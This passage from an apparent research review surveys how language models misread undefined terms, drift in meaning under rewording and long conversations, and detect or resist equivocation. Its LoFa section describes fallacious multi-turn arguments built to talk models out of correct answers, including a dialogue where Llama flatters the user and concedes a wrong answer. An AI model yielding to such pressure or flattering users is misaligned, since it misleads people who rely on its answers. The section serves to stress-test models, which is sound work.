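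Across all three types of word, GPT-6-astra's error rate on the same questions fell from 18.2 to 1.8 percent when it received short definitions that another model had drafted from the source. Comparing its 99.8 percent and 36.5 percent doesn't measure how much a definition helps, because those figures come from different sets of questions.

Wu and Xiao also tested whether a model could supply the missing definition itself. On 761 questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 70 percent correctly with no definition and 97 percent with the original definition. When it first wrote its own explanation of the term without seeing the source, it answered 71 percent correctly. Its explanations corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Asking a model to define its terms before answering can reveal its assumptions, but it can't supply a definition from a document the model hasn't read.

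Models wrote the questions and the answer keys, which could have made the definitions look more useful than they were. For instance, if the correct option repeated words from the definition, a model could pick it by matching words. Wu and Xiao separately examined 180 questions where a check found that shared words did not point to the correct option. Accuracy was 62 percent without a definition, 91 percent with the original definition and 54 percent with the model's own explanation, so the main result held up.

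Two other models checked a sample of 20 answer keys from each set of questions against the sources. Both agreed with 18 of the 20 keys for the invented vocabularies, but with only 13 for contracts. They agreed with 3 for a set based on Reddit communities and 5 for a set based on a cryptocurrency exchange, and Wu and Xiao treat those two sets as exploratory.

Another limitation is that these tests were multiple-choice and forced the model to choose an option. They don't measure how often a model in a real conversation would ask what "Trademarks" covers, or warn that the answer depends on a definition it hasn't been given.

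### Why confidence gives little warning

Wu and Xiao tested whether a model is less certain when it lacks a definition, which would let a system look up definitions only in those cases. They asked DeepSeek V4 Flash each of 761 questions ten more times, with some randomness in its answers. Of the 229 questions it had originally answered wrongly, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times on 93, and a majority vote was still wrong on 142. Voting helped least with redefined common words, where 65 percent of the errors remained, compared with 43 percent for words used in their usual sense.

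The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong answer looked less certain than a randomly chosen right one. A useful warning signal would score close to 1, and guessing would score 0.5. For redefined common words, disagreement among the ten answers scored 0.56 and the model's stated confidence scored 0.46. Across all types of word, both scored about 0.62.

Such signals might fail because a model's confidence concerns the question as the model has interpreted it. The question may be easy for a model that reads "Trademarks" in its ordinary sense, and its answer would be right if the word had that sense. Casanova and colleagues found something similar when they gave models definitions from the wrong dataset. Average stated confidence stayed between 85 and 91 percent, close to the 87 percent that the models reported with no definition. The researchers point out that a model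 has no particular reason to treat the definition in its prompt as the wrong one.

Confidence became more useful once the definition was available. Jev, a model that reports a confidence score with each answer, scored 0.64 on the invented vocabularies without definitions and 0.82 with them. The definitions also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the increase doesn't prove that Jev became better at judging its own answers. The increase does fit the idea that confidence can reveal difficulty with a question but not a misunderstanding of one of its words.

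Checking with a second model may not reveal the problem either. On the invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78 percent of the questions that GPT-6-astra missed, compared with the 29 percent we would expect if their errors were unrelated. Some of these questions may have been hard for every model, but agreement between models is still weak evidence that they are using the right definition.

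### How retrieval separates a term from its definition

Many AI systems answer questions about long documents by splitting the document into passages, ranking them by how relevant they seem to the question, and giving the model only the top few. This method, called retrieval, can separate a term from its definition. A contract usually defines a term once and then uses it without explanation, because the writer expects the reader to have the whole document. A question about reporting unauthorised use of trademarks closely resembles the reporting clause but may share little more than the word "Trademarks" with the definition, so the system may retrieve the clause without the definition.

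Wu and Xiao tested several retrieval methods on commercial contracts, retrieving eight passages for each question. Those passages included the relevant definition in only 29 to 44 percent of cases. Without the definition, a model can give an answer that agrees with every passage it was given but is wrong under the contract.

Making a model rely more heavily on the retrieved passages doesn't supply definitions that those passages leave out. Wu and Xiao tried contrastive decoding, which strengthens the influence of the supplied text on each word the model writes. It lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B by 2.8 percentage points. Adding definitions for the defined terms that the system detected worked better, and in one test it raised accuracy from 82.1 to 88.2 percent.

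A model that has the definition may still lack other information it needs. GPT-5.6-terra answered 1,500 contract questions with and without the contracts' own definitions. The definitions raised its accuracy from 78.7 to 84.0 percent, correcting 163 of its 320 errors but turning 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and one question depended on a redacted exhibit.

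Faulty questions may account for some of the remaining errors. One of the researchers reviewed nine contract questions, most of them chosen because the checking models had disagreed, and judged six invalid or insufficiently supported by the source. On a separate set of 671 questions built more closely around the definitions, the contracts' own wording raised accuracy from 77.2 to 98.2 percent. How much a definition helps therefore depends heavily on the questions asked.

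It is also unclear how often the answer to an ordinary question depends on a special definition. Wu and Xiao added definitions to two existing contract tasks that they hadn't designed for this purpose, and the scores changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. The risk is probably greatest when a question is about a borderline case, such as a name that resembles a trademark but isn't on the list.

Web search can also separate a figure from its definition. A search for "child poverty rate 2025" might return a paragraph with the figure of 13.4 percent, while the explanation of what counts as income is on another page. The model would then have to rely on its default meaning of "poverty", and the paragraph might not indicate that the Census Bureau used a narrower one.

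## How rewording, repetition and long conversations change the answer

If the meaning a model gives an undefined word depends on the surrounding text, rewording the question, asking it again or continuing the conversation could each change that meaning. Researchers have measured how often answers change under these conditions, but most weren't studying definitions. Answers can also change for many other reasons, so the results don't directly measure how often models silently switch definitions.

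### Three measures of consistency

Paraphrase agreement compares a model's answers to several wordings of the same question. One measure of it, the mismatch rate, is the share of questions where the model's answer to the original wording differs from its most common answer across all wordings. Repeat agreement compares a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated exactly. It measures how much answers vary by chance, since most systems choose their words with some randomness.

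Complement consistency compares a claim with its opposite. A researcher asks for the probability that the claim is true and, in a separate conversation, for the probability that its opposite is true. If the model reports *q*₀ and *q*₁, the discrepancy is

δ = *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1

If a model gives a probability of 0.8 that the hospital walkout was a protest and 0.5 that it was not, then δ = 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3, when it should be 0. If the model gives 0.4 for another claim and 0.3 for its negation, δ is −0.3. The two values average 0, as they would if the model were perfectly consistent, so researchers also report the average absolute value of δ, which here is 0.3.

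A silent switch could produce a positive discrepancy. If the model applied CAMEO's definition of a protest to the claim and ACLED's to its opposite, it could be confident of both. But a tendency to agree with whatever claim is in the prompt would do the same, and we can't tell from the number alone which happened. These measures also miss any switch that leaves the answer unchanged, such as one between two definitions that both count a large peaceful march as a protest.

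### Rewording a question

Elazar and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models often answered reworded factual questions inconsistently. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 more recent models, from small Qwen models to GPT-4.1, on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematical problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic checks to confirm the meaning hadn't changed. They turned off the models' random choice of words, so any differences between answers should come from the wording of the questions.

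GPT-4.1's results show that overall accuracy is a poor guide to individual answers. The change in accuracy in the table compares the accuracy of answers to the original wording with that of the most common answer across all wordings.

| Question set | Change in accuracy (points) | Mismatch rate | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | +0.1 | 14% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.2 | 9% | 21% |
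| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.4 | 3% | 15% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | −3.5 | 5% | 8% |

On SimpleQA, rewording hardly changed GPT-4.1's accuracy because the model gained about as many correct answers as it lost. The mismatch rate on factual questions also depends on how the researchers labelled answers. They used three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. A model that answers one wording and declines another therefore counts as inconsistent, but one that gives two different wrong answers doesn't. People checked about 1,250 of the paraphrases and judged that 92 to 98 percent had exactly the same meaning as the original question, so faulty paraphrases could explain some of the mismatches, especially where the rate is low.

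Larger Qwen models were more consistent than smaller ones, and letting them reason in writing also helped, but neither removed the problem. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) similarly reports conflicting answers to two exam questions about the same legal limit on the use of one donor's sperm.

A model that often guesses will look inconsistent because it doesn't know the answers. *FormInv* (2026) avoids this by comparing models only on the 43 theorems that all of them judged correctly in the standard wording. DeepSeek V3 changed its answer on 2 of these in response to at least one paraphrase, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 18. Because a theorem counts if even one paraphrase changes the answer, both numbers would probably rise with more paraphrases.

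Adding meaningless text to a prompt can change the answer even when the question stays the same. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points. To measure the effect on individual questions, they asked each one 20 times with the made-up words and 20 times without. In the tenth of questions where GPT-5.5's accuracy fell most, its probability of answering correctly dropped by 4 to 12 points, depending on the benchmark, after allowing for chance. For Mistral Large 3, the drop was as large as 53 points.

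### Asking the same question again

Repeating an identical request shows how much of the variation across paraphrases is due to the wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) measured both kinds of variation in models that score a sequence of images against a written instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across ten identical requests and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction, nearly six times as much.

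Users rarely send a chatbot ten paraphrases of a question, but many people ask the same question. For *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 270 requests for security or privacy advice that real users had sent to chatbots, and gave each request to five models ten times. Three of the models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) also graded all the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the three grades because GPT-5.5 and Gemini had each rated their own answers highest. The same three models extracted the sentences that addressed each point on a checklist, and software then estimated whether the sentences from each pair of runs implied one another.

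| Model | Average quality (out of 10) | Prompts answered consistently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.67 | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.52 | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.47 | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.71 | 97.4% |

Llama 4 gave the worst advice and was also the most consistent. The threshold for consistency was fairly lenient, however. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and if nine runs agree and one contradicts them, only 9 pairs conflict. The average score could then be as high as 0.8, well above the threshold of 0.5, even though one user in ten would receive advice that contradicts what the other nine were told.

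In one example, the user asked whether HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections, makes a site safe. One answer from Claude Opus 4.7 listed two guarantees that HTTPS provides, encryption and validation of the site's domain name. In another run, the model's answer listed encryption as the only guarantee. Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality.

This might be a change of definition. In a strict sense, a "guarantee" covers only what can't go wrong, and the companies that validate domain names occasionally make mistakes. But the second answer may have left out a fact. The commercial models could also search the web, so the two runs may have relied on different pages. Kim and colleagues classify the pair as a contradiction without tracing its cause. To show a silent switch, we would need the reasoning behind the use of "guarantee" in each answer.

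Answers can also differ between runs without contradicting each other. Two answers from Gemini 3.1 agreed on the usual file permissions in Linux, but only one added that private data needs stricter settings. A user who follows the shorter answer may end up less secure, even though both answers use every word in the same sense.

### A claim and its opposite

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) tests complement consistency in simulated discussions between copies of a language model. Each copy receives a claim, the probability it gave earlier and its neighbours' probabilities, then reports a new probability. The complementary version replaces the claim with its opposite and every probability *p* with 1 − *p*. Both versions contain the same information, so the two reported probabilities should add up to 1.

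For Qwen3-4B they summed to 1.18 on average across 2,304 states from a simulation. On 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations, the average discrepancy was +0.19. It was +0.35 for claims the fact-checkers had supported and +0.02 for those they had refuted. The average for refuted claims was close to zero because positive and negative errors cancelled out, and their average absolute discrepancy was 0.29.

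Real claims can lack a clear opposite, so Imel and Qi also invented 24 situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. They tested Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Asking about "blue" instead of "red" caused a discrepancy two to ten times as large as the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. Both claims were affirmative, so difficulty with the word "not" can't explain this. Still, when the models were given evidence of the outcome, Qwen and Llama were exactly consistent on nearly three-quarters of the pairs. All three models are small, and larger ones may do better.

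Political questions are harder to reverse. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, then reversed the questions. By majority vote over three wordings of each version, the models changed sides in 27 of 216 cases (12.5 percent). GPT-4o and DeepSeek never did, GPT-5 did twice, and Mistral-7B did eight times.

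Some of the reversed questions are real opposites, such as whether Russia was "justified" or "unjustified" in starting its 2022 military campaign against Ukraine, but others aren't. In one pair, the first question is whether the Palestinians are entitled to their land and the second is whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs. Someone who believes both peoples are entitled to land there can consistently answer yes to both, but a scoring rule that treats the questions as opposites could count this as a change of sides. The pair "Should men and women have the same rights?" and "Should men have more rights than women?" has the same problem, since someone who thinks women should have more rights would answer no to both.

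### When loaded words change the question

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stance on a political issue follows the user's vocabulary. They wrote pairs of questions on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Both questions in each pair asked about the same policy, but one used wording associated with one side, such as "undocumented migrants", and the other used the opposing side's wording, such as "illegal immigrants".

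The researchers scored each answer on a five-point scale, where a higher score meant more support for the side they had labelled "pro". Across seven open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters), answers to "pro" wording scored an average of 0.88 points higher than answers to "anti" wording, out of a possible difference of 4 points. The average covers both multiple-choice and free-text answers.

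The change of wording reversed which side these seven models supported in 16.9 percent of pairs. The rate for three closed models was 4.2 percent, but it varied greatly among them. In multiple-choice answers, it was 20.9 percent for GPT-6 Luna and at most 0.9 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The size of the shift also varied by topic, averaging 1.10 points across all ten models for questions about Gaza and 0.28 for immigration.

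Chance can't easily explain these results, because random variation would move answers in both directions, but these moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. The reversal rates are less certain than the shift, because the rate for free-text answers from the open-weight models ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on which model judged the stance.

Not every such change is an inconsistency. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out that the paired terms aren't strict synonyms, and that the assumptions a loaded word carries are part of what they were testing. A person who enters a country without papers to claim asylum is undocumented, but whether that person is there illegally depends on the law. A policy on "illegal immigrants" might therefore cover fewer people than one on "undocumented migrants", and a reader could reasonably support one and oppose the other.

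The same is true of "Should the police break up the protest?" and "Should the police break up the riot?" Under ACLED's definitions, "riot" adds the information that the crowd was violent, so a model that answers no to the first question and yes to the second may be using each word consistently. But if the questions are about the same crowd and the model already knows what that crowd did, the label adds no information, and a different answer needs another explanation. A model that knows nothing else about the crowd and gives the same answer to both questions may have missed a real difference.

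Calling a crowd a riot also makes a claim about it. In a separate test, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues stated such claims openly in the question, for instance by mentioning either pressure on public services or economic growth before asking about immigration. The effect averaged 1.22 points across the open-weight models, which was larger than the effect of vocabulary. Some of the effect of loaded words may therefore come from such claims rather than from uncertainty about what the words mean.

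### What a long conversation changes

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model as a conversation gets longer, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called representations. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether a yes-or-no answer was factual.

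The researchers started with a game of "opposite day", in which the user asked for the opposite of every real answer. After a few exchanges, the classifier began to rate false answers as factual and true ones as false. One could call this an announced change of meaning, because "yes" now stood for "no". They therefore retrained the classifier with examples from the game so that it would recognise factual answers whether or not the game was on.

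They then gave the model two conversations that it hadn't written. In one, a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the power of chakras, which are spiritual energy centres, and eventually called itself a god. On general science questions the classifier still mostly separated true answers from false ones. On questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), its ratings reversed. The model's answers also changed:

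| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts (consciousness conversation) | 99% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| General facts (chakras conversation) | 99% | 95% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues think the model was probably playing a role. When they gave it an argument between two chatbots, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the classifier's ratings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a conscious language model with the same name as the model they were testing.

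This shows that a model can treat the same statement as factual at one point in a conversation and false at another, but not that any word changed its meaning. The classifier responds to whole questions with their answers, so a reversal on "Do you experience qualia?" has at least two explanations. The model might have begun to use "experience" in a weaker sense that fits a computer program, or it might have kept the ordinary sense while speaking as a character who has experiences. The argument between the chatbots favours the second explanation, but testing it would require asking the model at several points what "experience" means and having it sort the same examples each time. The study also covered few conversations and didn't establish what causes the reversals.

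Definitions could also drift in a conversation without any visible contradiction. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes this possibility using the game of twenty questions, in which a model secretly chooses an object and the user tries to guess it. The model's target can change partway through while every answer so far remains true of both objects. The user would notice nothing until the model revealed the object.

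An unstated definition of "protest" could change in the same way. A model might confirm that a march of 5,000 people was a protest, then that a rally of 300 was, and each answer would fit both ACLED's definition and the Crowd Counting Consortium's. If the user then asks about a lone man with a placard, the answer will show which definition the model is using now, but not whether it used that definition for the earlier answers.

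### Contradictions in long texts

A model can also contradict itself within a single long text. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and counted the contradictions with an automatic checker. GPT-5 averaged 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.52 and GPT-4o 0.71. The number of errors rose roughly in proportion to the length of the story. In a separate test, the checker found only 55 percent of the errors that researchers had planted, so the true rates are probably higher.

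For most of the types of error that Li and colleagues located in the text, the contradiction appeared roughly a quarter of the story's length after the original fact. The model also tended to be less certain of its next word in passages with contradictions. In two Qwen models, a standard measure of that uncertainty was 12 and 19 percent higher in these passages than in the stories as a whole. In the previous section's experiments with missing definitions, by contrast, low confidence was a poor warning of a misunderstood word.

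Stories and factual answers also differ in which mistakes matter. In one example, a patient called Michael Johnson has an identity card in the name of Robert Wilson. Here the same person is given two names, while in a silent change of definition a word's meaning changes.

Research reports are a closer match. *ReportLogic* (2026) describes AI-written reports in which each number seems reasonable in its own passage but conflicts with requirements stated elsewhere. The invented answer about child poverty, which mixed two measures, had a similar flaw.

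Yet a count of contradictions would probably leave that answer out. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts two claims as contradictory only if they share the same conditions, time and measurement convention. The grading instructions in *TVIR* (2026), a project on AI-written research reports, exclude inconsistent terminology unless it leads to a direct contradiction. These rules are sensible, but a report with no recorded contradictions could still contain many silent changes of definition.

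### How much of this is a change of definition?

Much of the measured inconsistency occurs where no definition is in dispute. The token in Imel and Qi's experiment was either red or blue, and the theorems in *FormInv* use technical terms with fixed meanings. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models about relations such as "before", "north-east of" and "mother of", and none was fully consistent. Given a family tree, DeepSeek-R1 concluded that the same person was one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother, a contradiction that a changed definition of "grandmother" does not plausibly explain.

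To test for a link with ambiguity, Zhang and colleagues had three models flag ambiguous or incomplete questions among the 1,690 in their experiment. The flagged questions were no more likely than others to be affected by the made-up words. The model's own uncertainty about a question modestly predicted how much its answers would change. The lack of a link with ambiguity is evidence against it as the main cause, but the evidence comes from benchmark questions that have an accepted answer. Results might differ for questions about racism or poverty.

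Some changed answers look like changes of definition. Alali and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether demands for democracy had triggered the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010. It answered yes, and cited slogans such as "freedom" and "dignity" as evidence of a movement for democratic change. When a brief counterargument came before the question, it answered no, and described dignity as one of the real motives and democracy as a means of achieving it. Both answers mention the same slogans and economic grievances, but only the first treats a demand for dignity as a demand for democracy. The case isn't conclusive, because neither answer defines "democracy" and the counterargument may have led the model to weigh the same causes differently.

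A better test would repeat the consistency experiments with the same definition in every version of the question. This should make changes caused by an unsettled definition rarer without removing those with other causes. Adding the definition also makes the prompt longer, which can itself affect answers, so a third set of prompts should contain an equally long passage on another subject.

Suppose, using invented figures, that rewording changes a model's verdict on 30 percent of borderline events when the prompt doesn't define "protest", 28 percent when it includes the unrelated passage, and 12 percent when it includes ACLED's definition. Compared with the unrelated passage, the definition would have removed 16 of the 28 percentage points, and something else would have caused the remaining 12. Repeating each prompt would show how much of that remainder was due to chance.

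If answers change because the model switches between ACLED's definition and CAMEO's, they should change mostly on events that the two definitions classify differently, such as the hospital walkout. If they change just as often on large peaceful marches, switching definitions probably isn't the cause.

The same control would help with loaded words. Both versions of an immigration question could state that the term means people who live in the country without legal permission. If the model's stance still changed with the term, the reason couldn't be a difference in whom the terms cover, though it could be their tone. In a conversation, the researcher could restate the definition before each test question.

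None of these experiments on rewording, repetition or complements reports such a comparison. Mamaev and colleagues provide half of it with their paraphrase floor, which shows that some labels change even when every prompt contains the same definition in different words. They give no matching figure for prompts without a definition.

The study closest to the full control compares different models rather than different wordings. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had language models rate political parties and public figures in the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10, first without and then with written definitions of the scales. The definitions moved the ratings by 1.8 points on average. They reduced the average gap between two raters by about 11 percent, from 2.81 points to 2.50, so most of the disagreement remained after both raters had the same definitions.

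The rest may still have involved meaning. Coders who examined the widest disagreements among the models traced about two-thirds of them to interpretation. One scale measured support for the state's basic political order. For a party that had overthrown a regime and now defended its replacement, the models' answers agreed on the facts but differed on whether "the regime" meant the old one or the new one. A more detailed definition could specify which, but Gara argues that this choice is itself a political judgement.

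## Whether models and automatic checkers can catch equivocation

A change of meaning does less harm if a system catches it before the user relies on the answer. A model might identify equivocation in a text it is given, resist an argument that relies on it, or notice it in its own answer. A model that does one of these well may not do the others well.

### Naming the fallacy

In a 2022 study, trained classifiers almost completely failed to identify equivocation. In *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments*, Sourati, Venkatesh and colleagues trained small language models to sort faulty arguments into thirteen types. Their best method had an F1 score of 0.63 across all types, where 1 is perfect. On equivocation, four of their five methods scored 0 and the fifth scored 0.065.

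The models had only 32 equivocations to learn from and 7 to be tested on. The researchers blamed this shortage and the fact that equivocation was the only fallacy of ambiguity in the data. They had tried to compensate by generating variants of each argument with some words replaced by similar ones, but this method may work badly for equivocation. In one of their examples, an officer tells someone to freeze, and the person argues that it was too hot to be freezing, so running away was justified. Replacing the first "freeze" with "stop" removes the double meaning, which makes the variant a poor example of the fallacy.

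General-purpose language models can attempt the task without special training. In *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave models single steps of reasoning and asked whether each was correct. GPT-4 drafted ten faulty steps for each of 232 fallacies, and human experts revised them. The experts then wrote a correct version of each faulty step, changing as little as possible, so that a model couldn't succeed just by recognising suspicious topics or phrases.

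GPT-4 judged 87.7 percent of steps correctly on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its lowest score across nine groups was 83.0 percent, on a group of fifteen fallacies of ambiguity. The older, weaker GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher on that group, at 84.3 percent. Small error rates also add up over a long argument. If its errors were independent, a judge that was right about 87.7 percent of steps would judge every step of a ten-step argument correctly only about 27 percent of the time.

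*Socrates or Smartypants* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of equivocation itself, using 502 joke posts from a Reddit forum where people ask deliberately foolish science questions. In one, a doctor has told a couple they are going to have "a sun", and the writer asks how to harness its energy. Two of the researchers labelled every post with one or more of 14 fallacies, and equivocation was among the three most common. Nine models then listed the fallacies they found.

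On average, the models listed equivocation for 67 percent of the posts the researchers had given that label. DeepSeek R1 did best with 89 percent, and Llama 3.1 did worst with 51 percent. Claude 3.7 scored 66 percent normally and 81 percent with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before answering.

A model could score higher on these percentages by listing more labels, because it got credit for including the right one however many wrong ones it added. All nine models also wrongly flagged as fallacious many of the 502 sound sentences that the researchers mixed in. Claude 3.7, for example, flagged the advice that beginners should start with a flat board as too general a rule. The models that reasoned before answering tended to raise more false alarms than DeepSeek V3 and Grok-2, which didn't reason first. A checker that raised false alarms this often would report changes of meaning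 even in answers that use every word consistently.

The jokes are also easier than the cases that matter most for factual answers. Xu and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 could write good equivocations from a simple instruction, which they attribute to surface associations between words, such as "pound" for a currency and a weight. Anyone who knows English can spot that kind of switch, but spotting a switch between two measures of child poverty requires knowing that both exist. None of the three teams built its test around rival definitions of a contested term, so the same models would probably do worse with "poverty" or "protest" than they did on these tests.

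### Resisting the argument

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tested whether fallacies could talk models out of correct answers. Their benchmark, LoFa, has 1,952 factual questions and an argument for a wrong answer to each question in almost every one of ten fallacious styles. The test proceeds as follows:

1. The researchers ask the question. If the model answers wrongly, the test ends, because the model may not know the answer.
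2. They assert the wrong answer without any argument. If the model accepts it, the test ends, because the model didn't need a fallacy to persuade it.
3. They present up to three arguments in the same fallacious style and repeat the question after each one. The test ends if the model chooses a wrong answer.

The resistance score after *k* arguments is

LFR@*k* = (valid questions that the model still hasn't answered wrongly after *k* arguments) ÷ (all valid questions)

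A question is valid for a model if the model passes the first two steps. "Don't know" counts as resistance, so a model's score doesn't fall if it becomes unsure of a correct answer. In a dialogue about learning styles, GPT-3.5 switched from the right answer to "Don't know" after one argument and gave a wrong answer only after the third.

The table gives scores after three arguments. The first dataset consists of multiple-choice questions from a collection called Natural Questions.

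| Model | Equivocation, first dataset | Equivocation, yes/no questions | Equivocation, all four datasets | All ten fallacies, all four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 32% | 26% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8% | 17% | 20% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 19% | 24% | 29% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49% | 52% | 56% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92% | 65% | 87% | 89% |

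Equivocation was by far the most effective fallacy against the Llama models. Larger Llama models were less susceptible to fallacies on average, but the 70B model was more susceptible to equivocation than the 8B one. The results also depend on the questions. DeepSeek-V3 seems almost unaffected on the first dataset, but it was misled on about a third of the yes/no questions.

These models are old. Shen and colleagues queried the closed ones between May and July 2025, when GPT-4 had been available for two years. The scores are therefore better evidence that equivocation can work on a language model than of how often it would work on one released in late 2026. Reasoning may help, since prompting GPT-4 to think step by step made it more resistant to most of the fallacies on the first dataset.

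One of the printed dialogues shows how a model can point out a change of meaning and still accept it. Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered that Qatar was to host the 2022 World Cup. The researchers first argued that Brazil was the true host because its music and football culture created the atmosphere. The model objected that "host" normally means the country that organises the event and provides the infrastructure. After a second argument, it suggested calling Brazil the "spiritual host" and Qatar the "official host". The third argument cited a Brazilian broadcaster's streaming rights. The model complimented the user on these "semantic pivots", conceded that Brazil was "in a sense" hosting, and chose Brazil when asked the original question again.

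The concession might have been harmless, because Brazil may well be a host in some stretched sense. But the model then used it to answer a question about hosts in the ordinary sense. That was equivocation by the model too, even though it had drawn the right distinction two replies earlier. A label such as "official host" prevents this mistake only if the model checks which sense applies to the question.

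LoFa's arguments differ from silent switches because the printed examples announce their new definitions. In one example, the question is which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The correct answer is oxygen, but the argument changes it to silicon with the line "Redefine 'abundance' as structural necessity". An open redefinition gives the model a clear warning, but it may also work like an instruction, because models often adopt a definition that a user supplies. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether a silent switch would be easier or harder to resist.

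The arguments could also draw on invented facts, which another model had written to support the wrong answer. A model might therefore have been swayed by a fake statistic rather than by the change of meaning. But the writers of all ten kinds of argument received the same mix of true and invented facts, and the results still differed greatly. Llama-3.1-405B resisted circular reasoning on 93 percent of valid questions but equivocation on only 29 percent. The kind of argument evidently mattered, though it could have affected how persuasively each writer used the invented facts.

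### What a contradiction detector can find

A model can name or resist a fallacy without examining its own writing. A common way to check an answer is to look for contradictions. A simple detector splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with every other, asks a model whether the two claims in each pair could be true together, and reports the pairs that couldn't. An answer with *n* claims has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 claims require 435 comparisons. To save time, a system can compare only claims about the same subject, or ask one judge to find any contradiction in the whole answer.

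Such a detector would probably not flag the invented answer about the expanded Child Tax Credit, which mixed two poverty measures. As worded, the answer's two figures and its conclusion that child poverty fell can all be true together, so the detector would find no contradiction.

The detector can also flag compatible claims, for instance if an answer calls the hospital walkout a protest in CAMEO's sense and later denies that it was one in ACLED's sense. The flag is useful because the reader deserves an explanation. But calling either claim false would be a mistake, and deleting one to "repair" the answer would remove a true statement and leave the other without its definition.

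To prevent such false alarms, *Beyond Correctness* instructs human annotators and automatic judges to mark a contradiction only if they can locate two specific passages that can't both be true. The passages must concern the same object, quantity or conclusion and share the same conditions, time and measurement convention, and the answer mustn't have withdrawn either passage. An answer that gives different results under different assumptions isn't contradictory if it distinguishes the assumptions.

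These instructions don't settle how to treat silent switches. Two passages that use different conventions don't count as a contradiction, because a contradiction requires a shared convention. But the exemption for different conventions applies only when the answer distinguishes them, which it doesn't do in a silent switch. A judge who sees only the text may assume that the conventions are the same and flag the pair, while one who knows both codebooks may let it pass. Checkers therefore need a separate label, such as "definition unclear", so that the better-informed judge can report the switch.

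Even ordinary contradictions are hard for automatic judges to find. *Beyond Correctness* compared five judge models with human labels on 2,500 answers to questions about images. The judges' F1 scores were 56 to 63 percent for contradictions and 90 to 95 percent for stray working notes in an answer. One judge, Hy3, found 70 percent of the contradictions, but only 49 percent of its flags were correct. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which judges disagreed, so the scores may be higher on a typical sample.

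A newer test gave similar results for text. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), Liu, Xue and colleagues used 1,646 items, 538 of which contained a contradiction. Some were news articles, encyclopaedia entries and stories into which people or software had inserted contradictory statements, and others were step-by-step solutions. The general-purpose model gpt-6-sol reached a balanced accuracy of 77 percent, its lowest score across the five kinds of error tested. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on items with and without a contradiction, so guessing scores 50 percent.

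Liu and colleagues also tried five cheaper "decision models", which choose between fixed verdicts without explaining them. These scored between 58 and 73 percent. One, jev, missed 49 percent of the contradictions in the documents and 81 percent of those in the step-by-step solutions. The researchers also asked gpt-6-sol for a verdict without an explanation, so it might do better if it could compare passages in writing.

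Another approach is to penalise contradictions while training the model that writes the answers. *Beyond Correctness* did this with two small Qwen models, using a penalty that also covered three other faults. Compared with training on correctness alone, the share of answers with a contradiction fell from 13.8 to 11.0 percent in one model but rose from 9.9 to 10.9 percent in the other. A stronger penalty might work better, but it wouldn't affect the child poverty answer, which contains no contradiction.

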